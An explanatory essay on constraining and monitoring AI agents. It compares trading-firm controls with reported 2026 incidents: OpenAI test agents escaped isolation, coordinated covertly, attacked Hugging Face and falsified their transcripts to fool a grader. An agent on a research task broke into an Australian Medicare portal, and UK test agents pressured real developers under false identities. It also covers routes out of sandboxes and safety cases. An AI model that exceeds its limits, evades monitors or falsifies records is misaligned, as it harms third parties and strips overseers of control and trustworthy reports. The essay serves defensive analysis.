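The automatic shutdown after repeated trades is well suited to a failure like Knight's. After a shutdown, the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Other EU requirements address further weaknesses at Knight. Firms must test their systems, including their monitoring, at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. They must also test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, much as Replit now keeps its development and production databases apart.

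An alert within five seconds is fast by human standards, but at Knight's average pace, the firm's positions would have grown by about $12 million in that time, before anyone had read the alert. The EU rules therefore require the firm's own software to block orders that threaten its risk limits, rather than relying on monitoring to catch this kind of error.

ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that a firm must be able to withdraw all its orders at once with a single decision. This *kill function* cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so it could not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. Shutting down a trading system can also disrupt the market, so a firm must be able to do it without causing disruption.

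The logs of exchanges and brokers provide a second source of evidence for checking the firm's logs, as the bank statement does for the purchasing agent. If a faulty router fails to record a trade, the exchange will still have a record of it.

### When trading firms use AI

Trading firms now use AI to decide what to buy and sell. ESMA (2026), a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, sets out how existing controls apply to this use of AI. The text, as published by the Dutch regulator AFM, describes AI systems that generate trading signals that conventional software acts on, often with no human intervention. Firms should take the risks of these signals into account when they set their limits. But a maximum order value works the same way whether a neural network or a fixed formula produced the signal.

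The briefing also tells firms to prevent loops by checking the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check that SMARS lacked.

However, European supervisors expect firms to understand their algorithms as well as limit them. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and the briefing concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. A firm that uses a large neural network may find explaining it much harder than setting a maximum order value.

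### Citigroup's $444 billion order

A later incident in London allows a direct comparison between limits, warnings and monitoring. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. The initial mistake was human, but the order then passed through automated systems with several layers of controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, follows it through them:

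1. Two *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the order.
2. The trader also received *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, and overrode all of them. They appeared in a single pop-up with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling.
3. A second pop-up showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
4. Controls in the next system blocked or suspended orders worth about $170 billion more.
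5. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything 14 minutes after entering the order. By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. It lost $48 million.

Limits that took effect without the trader's agreement therefore stopped about $418 billion, or 94% of the order. The soft blocks and the two teams responsible for monitoring stopped none of it. One team failed to pass on 284 alerts. The other used software that filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's regulator of large banks. That team sent its first email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

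A hard block on the total value of a group of shares could have stopped the whole order at the first step. Citigroup's New York desk had one, but its London desk didn't. London's limit for each stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup later reduced to $250 million.

The incident supports putting constraints first, but it doesn't show that observation is unnecessary. Even after all the blocks, about $26 billion of mistaken orders could still have gone through during the day. The loss stayed at $48 million because the software spread its sales over the day and a person noticed the error in time. The slow pace of selling made the trader's 14-minute error much less costly than Knight's 45-minute one.

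### Rate, time and total

The same reasoning gives a simple limit on what the purchasing agent can lose. Let *r* be the most it can spend in a day, *t* the number of days until someone stops it, and *C* a cap on its total spending until a person renews the allowance. Then, if nobody renews it:

loss ≤ the smaller of *r* × *t* and *C*.

At $5,000 an order and 20 orders a day, *r* is $100,000 a day. If the agent buys only useless toner and someone stops it after one day, the company loses at most $100,000. If nobody stops it for 84 days, the company can lose $8.4 million. Halving the daily number of orders would halve both figures, but the loss would still grow until someone stopped the agent.

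A cumulative cap removes this dependence on time. If *C* is $200,000, the agent could reach it at the end of the second day, and the payment service would then refuse all its orders. The company could lose no more than $200,000 even if nobody was watching.

This depends on when the payment service counts an order. Suppose suppliers send invoices 20 days after each order, and the service counts only paid invoices. The agent could then order $2 million of toner before any of it counted toward the cap. Knight's position limits had the same weakness because they left out uncompleted orders. The European Commission requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

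The cap also interrupts useful work. If the company's genuine purchases come to $20,000 a day, the agent will reach $200,000 after ten working days, and someone will have to renew the allowance before it can buy more paper. The cap works best if that person has to compare the orders with stock before renewing, because the company then gets a review at least every $200,000. If they renew it automatically, each renewal allows another $200,000 of waste, and the total again depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed.

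### Harm that a spending cap does not count

A spending limit also limits the loss when an agent buys toner, because the company can't lose more on the toner than it pays. But a trading firm that sells shares it doesn't own can lose more than the value of the sale, because the price may rise by any amount before the firm buys them back.

A firm's limits also don't measure losses to other people. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of trading during the incident, and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. A cap on Knight's positions would have reduced this harm, but nobody could work out the size of the harm from Knight's accounts.

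When an agent discloses data, there may be no suitable quantity to cap. Suppose the purchasing agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. The payment service records spending of $0, and the harm depends on what the competitor does with the prices. The company could limit the agent to reading 50 records a day, which would help against bulk theft. But the number of records is a poor measure of the possible harm, because a single record might contain a password while 50 others contain nothing sensitive.

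Stopping the agent also achieves less. A trading firm can sell unwanted shares, and a company can sometimes return unwanted toner, but neither can take back a price that a competitor has learned. If someone has used an agent to break into a computer system, they may have created another way in, which they can keep using after the company switches the agent off. They then have access until someone finds and removes it, and a cap on the agent's actions doesn't limit how long that takes.

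## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by agents under test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had left most of its usual safeguards out of the test and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from other people's computers. The incident therefore shows how much assurance isolation gave with few other safeguards in place.

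### The test and the claim that rested on isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a *flag*, as proof.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. Those classifiers would have blocked the behaviour the test measures. OpenAI also left out the standing instructions it gives its released models, and the second model that reviews risky actions in its coding product.

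The test also ran without the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The need to measure hacking skill is a weaker reason for leaving out the monitors, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm doesn't lower a model's score.

The safety of the test therefore depended on the claim that the agents were isolated and could not reach anyone else's systems. OpenAI had described the setup as a "highly isolated environment". According to its technical report, each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off software environment, with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software packages through an internal service, which had its own limited connection to the internet.

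### From the first warnings to the reports

The claim was false, because agents got past the isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages between agents, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
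| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brings down the package service. OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of it, and begins repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own research systems starts an investigation |
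| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, and two outside groups publish theirs |

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it made the cancellation request.

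The worst outcome for the purchasing agent was a violation that left no trace in the company's own log. OpenAI's systems did store its agents' actions and reasoning, but nobody was reading that record, so OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its agents were behind it.

### Scale and apparent motive

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model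 that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that looking for the test's answers was not the agents' main motive, because many of the agents could already produce the correct flags. Early reports from OpenAI in July and from Fortune (2026), in its coverage of Hugging Face's findings, had suggested that the agents were looking for the answers. In a separate summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat.

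The agents kept going because they misunderstood how they would be graded. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated grader to examine the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the specified weakness, which on many tasks could not work. They therefore looked for ways to fool the grader, and the attack on Hugging Face appears to have been mainly a search for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

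OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks caused much of this behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to take part.

The agents' instructions ruled out getting the flag in any way other than the intended one, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few agents refused. These agents were trying to pass a test, so an overseer can't assume that agents will probe a boundary only if someone gives them a harmful goal.

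### How far the records support the finding

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but a download looks the same whether an agent wants answers or clues about a grader. To tell these motives apart, the investigators needed the agents' stated reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and original reasoning. They also had a copy of the message board, and they traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

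The July agents' written reasoning is better evidence than the Replit agent's later statement that it had "panicked", because they wrote it as they worked and many of them gave similar reasons. However, it still shows only the reasons they stated.

The records also had gaps and possible errors:

- **Missing activity.** The transcripts covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board during the week of the attack.
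- **False entries.** In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record show a different action from the one they took. All the cases that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Possible changes to the messages.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that stored it. The investigators found no sign that agents had succeeded in altering messages.
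- **Unreliable analysis.** Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that they had lied.

In the cases the investigators saw, agents wanted to alter their transcripts to fool the automated grader, not people, and showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. This makes the reasoning more credible than the recorded actions in the affected transcripts. But agents that expected a person or a monitor to read their reasoning might have treated it differently.

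OpenAI also chose the investigation's dates, approved its questions, and could remove non-public information. The investigators took no payment. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to cover such root causes and to assess whether the developer's remedies would address them. Outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI's account for those questions.

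### The case that OpenAI built the isolation badly

One view of the incident is that containment can give strong assurance and OpenAI only needed better engineering. The main evidence for this is the package service. The agents could reach the service, and the service could reach the internet, so it was part of the boundary around the test. By the standard that Anderson's panel set in 1972, it should have been small enough to analyse completely. OpenAI instead used a general-purpose product from another company, and many test runs shared it.

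Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need this access. They could have asked a person or a separate agent to fetch the software and put it in a location that they could read but not change. This would have slowed the tests, but it would also have removed a live service that the agents could attack.

OpenAI also had evidence that the boundary had failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. After the outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within days. The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Better engineering would have helped, as would better communication between the team that saw the problem in May and the people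 who restarted the tests in July.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also gone beyond the intended limits in tests at two outside organisations. Kovacs, writing in SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, all tied to testing by a single security firm, Irregular. If one firm's tests account for many of the failures, the cause is more likely to be mistakes in setting up those tests than a general limit on what isolation can do.

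Schneider's theorem doesn't count against isolation either. "No agent in this test connects to an outside system" is a safety property, and a test environment with no route out would enforce it.

Supporters of this view also doubt that monitoring can replace a sound boundary. In a blog post, Alderson argues that "detection is not containment" and quotes Anthropic's admission that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A boundary that holds doesn't depend on anyone's decision, but people may stop taking a monitor seriously if it raises too many alarms.

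### The case that nobody can trust isolation without watching it

People who take the other view can accept all these criticisms of the package service and still argue that nobody can know a boundary holds without observing attempts to get through it. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolation before the incident, but the agents used previously undiscovered flaws. A more careful design would contain fewer flaws, but its builders would still not know which ones they had missed.

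A record with no violations doesn't prove that a restriction works, because it may only mean that no agent has tried hard enough to get past it. OpenAI's best evidence about its isolation came from the agents' attempts to get past it in May and June, which showed that it did not hold. OpenAI also learned from observing these attempts which part of the boundary was weak.

The risk can also grow during a test. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI assessed the risk once, at the start (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). An agent that works for days may gain new tools and abilities, and Alabi argues that each time it does, someone should decide again whether the task may continue. In July, agents that found the message board gained access to the discoveries of hundreds of other agents. Nobody could have reconsidered the task in response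 without knowing that the board existed.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. In an earlier test, OpenAI replayed a small set of its own past cases with new safeguards, and judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. Neither result shows how well the monitors would detect agents that act in unfamiliar ways or hide their reasoning.

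Alerts are also useful only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board. This was enough evidence to act on, but the staff advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

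Together, these steps could take about an hour. In July, agents took control of a Hugging Face server more than eleven hours after data first leaked from one. Even if the first alert had come only with the leak, this procedure could have prevented most of the later damage. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

### Agents that are less inclined to try

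OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. During training, some agents had received rewards after getting around limits in their environment, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and harness from OpenAI's released products reduced the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the bare test setup made the behaviour much more likely.

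But a lower rate does not guarantee that every agent will behave. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part. Those seven would have had much less help, but on the morning of 11 July a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. When tens of thousands of agents run at once, an overseer has to plan for the few that behave worst.

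### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI strengthened the isolation and the monitoring. Its technical report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

OpenAI continued to rely on isolation after the breach. In October, after another agent had briefly reached the internet during training, the company announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents use stored copies of web pages instead. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI now requires the limits on an agent's access to hold even against the agent's sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach them.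 The July tests had depended on a similar boundary, but OpenAI had not designed it to withstand hundreds of agents working together to get out.

Complete physical separation would be harder still. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said it would require research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted there considers isolation difficult but achievable.

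OpenAI tested its new environment by telling teams of its most capable hacking agents to find weaknesses in it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that confine agents, and a hidden way for agents to communicate.

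This is better evidence for the new isolation than OpenAI had for the old one, because strong attackers tried to break it and people examined the results. But the finding applies to the isolation and the monitors together. There could still be a route that agents could use if nobody was watching, so the finding would not justify switching the monitors off during a test, as OpenAI did in July.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, thinks that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. The July incident is weak evidence that control is futile, since OpenAI had left out several safeguards and had not acted on early warnings. It gives more support to his emphasis on defence, because Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that they were its own. Most of the agents had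 already stopped running early on 12 July, though, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

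## The Medicare portal incident and the delay in telling those affected

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself. About three weeks before that intrusion, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the agency that runs the website did not notice. The agency found out in September from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox 83 days after the access.

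Researchers use the website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, to look up aggregate figures about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

### What the agent was looking for and what it opened

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI gave the model research questions like those users might ask and expected it to answer from published statistics. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length, one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

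The agent had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate government body, but the institute's controls stopped it. It then turned to the Services Australia portal, which those controls did not protect.

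The agent read internal program files, settings and source code on the portal, listed files on the server, and wrote a small test file there. It also retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal holds no private data about individuals. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

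The harm was small, but the agent broke into a government server while on the harmless task of looking up a health statistic. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI had reason to expect attempts at hacking.

### How the access came to light

The dates below are in Australian time. Many reports use the US date for the access, 18 June, which gives a count of 84 days to the email.

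| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have learned of the incident | 92 |
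| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

OpenAI had a record of the access for up to 54 days before anyone examined it, and then knew about the access for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay.

OpenAI found the record because the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review older training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and using about 7,000 processors. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

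Services Australia had much less information. Albanese said that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests. A run of refusals can be a warning, but public websites refuse automated requests all the time, and staff who looked into these would not have known that they came from an AI agent or that OpenAI was running it. Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

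The first accounts were also too reassuring. OpenAI said in a September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords.

The government made a similar mistake about other websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the government announced the breach, Marles said the agents' dealings with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Within days, OpenAI reported that a model had obtained configuration data and operational logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Agents had also retrieved configuration data from a health reporting system in Victoria, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that data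 should have been accessible.

### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay and the choice of inbox. OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and its staff treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. The inbox they chose was for security tips from the public, and Services Australia checked it once a day.

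He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify those affected even with partial information. An early notice may be wrong, as the change about credentials shows, but an agency can act on an incomplete notice if the sender marks what is still unknown. If OpenAI had written "We have not yet checked whether the agent took credentials", Services Australia would have had enough reason to replace them. Waiting did not ensure accuracy either, since OpenAI's email still contained the mistake after at least 29 days of checking.

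Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if they misuse the internet. He said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and OpenAI was under close public scrutiny at the time.

### Assurance for the developer and for everyone else

Services Australia had set the restriction that failed, but did not know that an agent was testing it. OpenAI held the records that could identify the agent, and only OpenAI could switch it off. The company with the purchasing agent sets the restrictions, holds the records and can switch the agent off, but in the Medicare case these powers were split between two organisations that were not in contact.

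The two organisations would also need different claims. OpenAI might want to establish that none of its agents will open non-public files on someone else's system without OpenAI stopping it within an hour, which it could test against its own records. Services Australia needs to know that no outsider can open non-public files on this portal, and it can't establish that from OpenAI's records. Even if OpenAI had had perfect control of its agents, the portal would have had the same flaw, and another company's agent or a human hacker could have used it.

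OpenAI's assurances were also hard for outsiders to use. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that, before the Medicare case became public, the company told Reuters its review had found nothing "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". This may well have been true, since the Medicare incident was much smaller, but an agency could not tell from it whether an agent had entered its own systems.

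Anthropic told the October hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case of its models entering Australian government systems without authorisation. A search of that size gives Anthropic real evidence, but the Australian government mostly has to trust the result because it cannot search the transcripts itself.

An agency could check part of such a claim without seeing all of the developer's records. The developer could give the agency a list of the time and content of each request its agents sent to the agency's servers, and the agency could compare the list with its own logs. If the logs showed requests from the developer's network that were missing from the list, the agency would know the developer's account was incomplete. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence and a briefing, but only after deciding for itself that there was something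 to report.

Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sound advice for the agencies because a repaired portal is harder for any intruder to breach, including those whose operators never email to report what happened. It also shifts some of the cost of OpenAI's experiments to the people who run the websites. The Medicare portal was an old system holding statistics that the government considered non-sensitive, so there had been little reason to spend much on protecting it. The government has since asked for the data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform.

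### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, had a similar problem with its own agents that summer and reacted much faster. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026, using seven models on two simulated company networks. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the agents had live internet access so they could find their own tools. Like OpenAI in its July test, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

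In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's developers. One of the developers rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

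On 28 July unusual network traffic set off an alert. AISI's security team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

| | Medicare portal | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Research on public health spending | Hacking a simulated network |
| Who was watching at the time | Nobody, as far as is known | AISI's security team, through network alerts |
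| What revealed the behaviour | A later review of stored records | An alert during the tests |
| Who could stop the agent | OpenAI | AISI |
| Response | An email at least 29 days after discovery | Shutdown about an hour after the alert |

AISI could act within an hour because the people who received the alert worked for the organisation running the agents. They did not have to find out whose agents these were or persuade anyone else to stop them. The open-source developers were in the same position as Services Australia. They could reject the code, but they could not stop the agent that kept sending it or know that it came from a government test.

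The hour also covers only AISI's response. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the most serious incident lasted 34.5 hours. During that time another GitHub user publicly called the code malicious, and the agent replaced it with a new version. AISI was not monitoring its agents in real time, and has said that it is building such monitoring into future tests.

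These results are of little use for judging agents that nobody is watching. AISI knew when and on which machines its hacking agents were running, and had security staff on hand. A company whose employees use agents for routine research may not know this or have anyone to receive an alert. The rate of 10 runs in 122 probably overstates how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because it comes from models set to attack with their filters off. But the Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, and such tasks are so much more common than hacking tests that even a very low rate could produce many incidents.

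AISI's results might matter less if the agents thought everything was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility for AISI by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results.

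Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this makes monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "these people are part of the test" may treat the attack as harmless. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Identifying an agent and its operator

Several researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers so that people who encounter an agent can find out who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that closely match the Medicare case: an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and it may be unclear whom to contact to shut a system down.

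In a simple version, the operator would publish a cryptographic key, and its software would use the matching private key to sign each request an agent sends. A website could then verify that the request came from that operator. The operator would also publish contact details for reaching someone at any hour.

With such signatures, Services Australia could have searched its logs for every request from OpenAI's agents as soon as news of the Hugging Face breach appeared in July, without waiting for OpenAI's review. But a signature identifies the sender without showing whether the request is proper, so the agency would still have needed a reason to search.

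The signature also has to be enforced, because an agent that invents false identities, as one did in AISI's test, can't be relied on to label itself. The operator's own network equipment could add the signature to all outgoing traffic without relying on the agent. This would fail if the agent found another route to the internet, as the agents did in the Hugging Face breach. It would also fail when an agent works through another company's service, because the website would receive requests only from that service. OpenAI's agents retrieved some of the Australian health institute's statistics in this way, though that material appears to have been public.

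Criminals would not sign their agents' requests. A website could refuse every unsigned automated visitor, but it would then have to distinguish people from agents, and the most reliable way to do that is to make people prove who they are. Much of the loss of privacy would fall on visitors who don't use agents.

For people who do use agents, the cost depends on what the identifier reveals. Suppose a patient asks an agent to compare clinics for a skin condition and then to order a cream:

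- *The identifier names only the company that runs the agent.* The clinics and the pharmacy learn little about the patient, who is one of perhaps millions of users. After an incident, the company has to work out which agent was responsible.
- *Each task gets a new random code, and the company keeps a list of which user each code belongs to.* Websites can report the exact task without learning who the patient is. But the company now holds a list that thieves or governments may want.
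- *Each user has a permanent code.* A website can block one troublesome user's agents, but the clinics and the pharmacy can compare records and discover that they have the same customer.

The random code looks like the best compromise for most uses, though it is hard to decide how long the company should keep the list. Deleting it after 30 days would protect users, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare access, so the list could have been gone before anyone needed it. People who run an agent on their own computer gain little from any of these schemes, because the operator's name is their own.

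None of this applies to an agent in training, such as the Medicare agent, because it works for the developer and has no customer whose privacy is at stake. Signing its requests with OpenAI's name would not have reduced any user's privacy, although some websites might have blocked it or treated it differently, which would have made the training less realistic. OpenAI has since cut live internet access in these research environments, so whether agents should sign their requests now matters more for other developers and for agents already in use.

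## Safety cases for training and deploying frontier models

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's researchers could run an agent on the company's research systems only with an approved *safety case* for the work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. To write one for an agent, a developer has to state which harm the limits on the agent should prevent, why they will prevent it, and how anyone would find out if the limits failed.

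### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, worked out how AI developers could use safety cases, an idea that some researchers, governments and companies had begun to discuss. In their account, a safety case has four parts:

- The *objective* is what must be true for the system to be safe enough, such as a limit on the chance of a disaster.
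- The *argument* breaks the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The *evidence*, such as test results, supports the claims.
- The *scope* is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The safety case's objective must also concern an outcome. A developer could truthfully say "We tested the agent with the best available methods" about a dangerous agent, because the statement describes a process. Knight Capital's chief executive similarly certified in 2012 that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule.

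Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a general-purpose model that anyone can use online. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside testers. The scope allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

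Arguing that a model can't cause a harm is convenient because the argument holds whatever the model's motives are. Developers of the most capable agents can no longer argue this about hacking, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Buhl and colleagues anticipated that developers of more dangerous models would need to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model won't use its abilities to cause it. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) addresses an especially hard case, in which a model may hide its abilities and aims from its testers.

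Some engineers think safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Safety cases for frontier AI also have no settled method, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate "nascent".

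### A safety case for the purchasing agent

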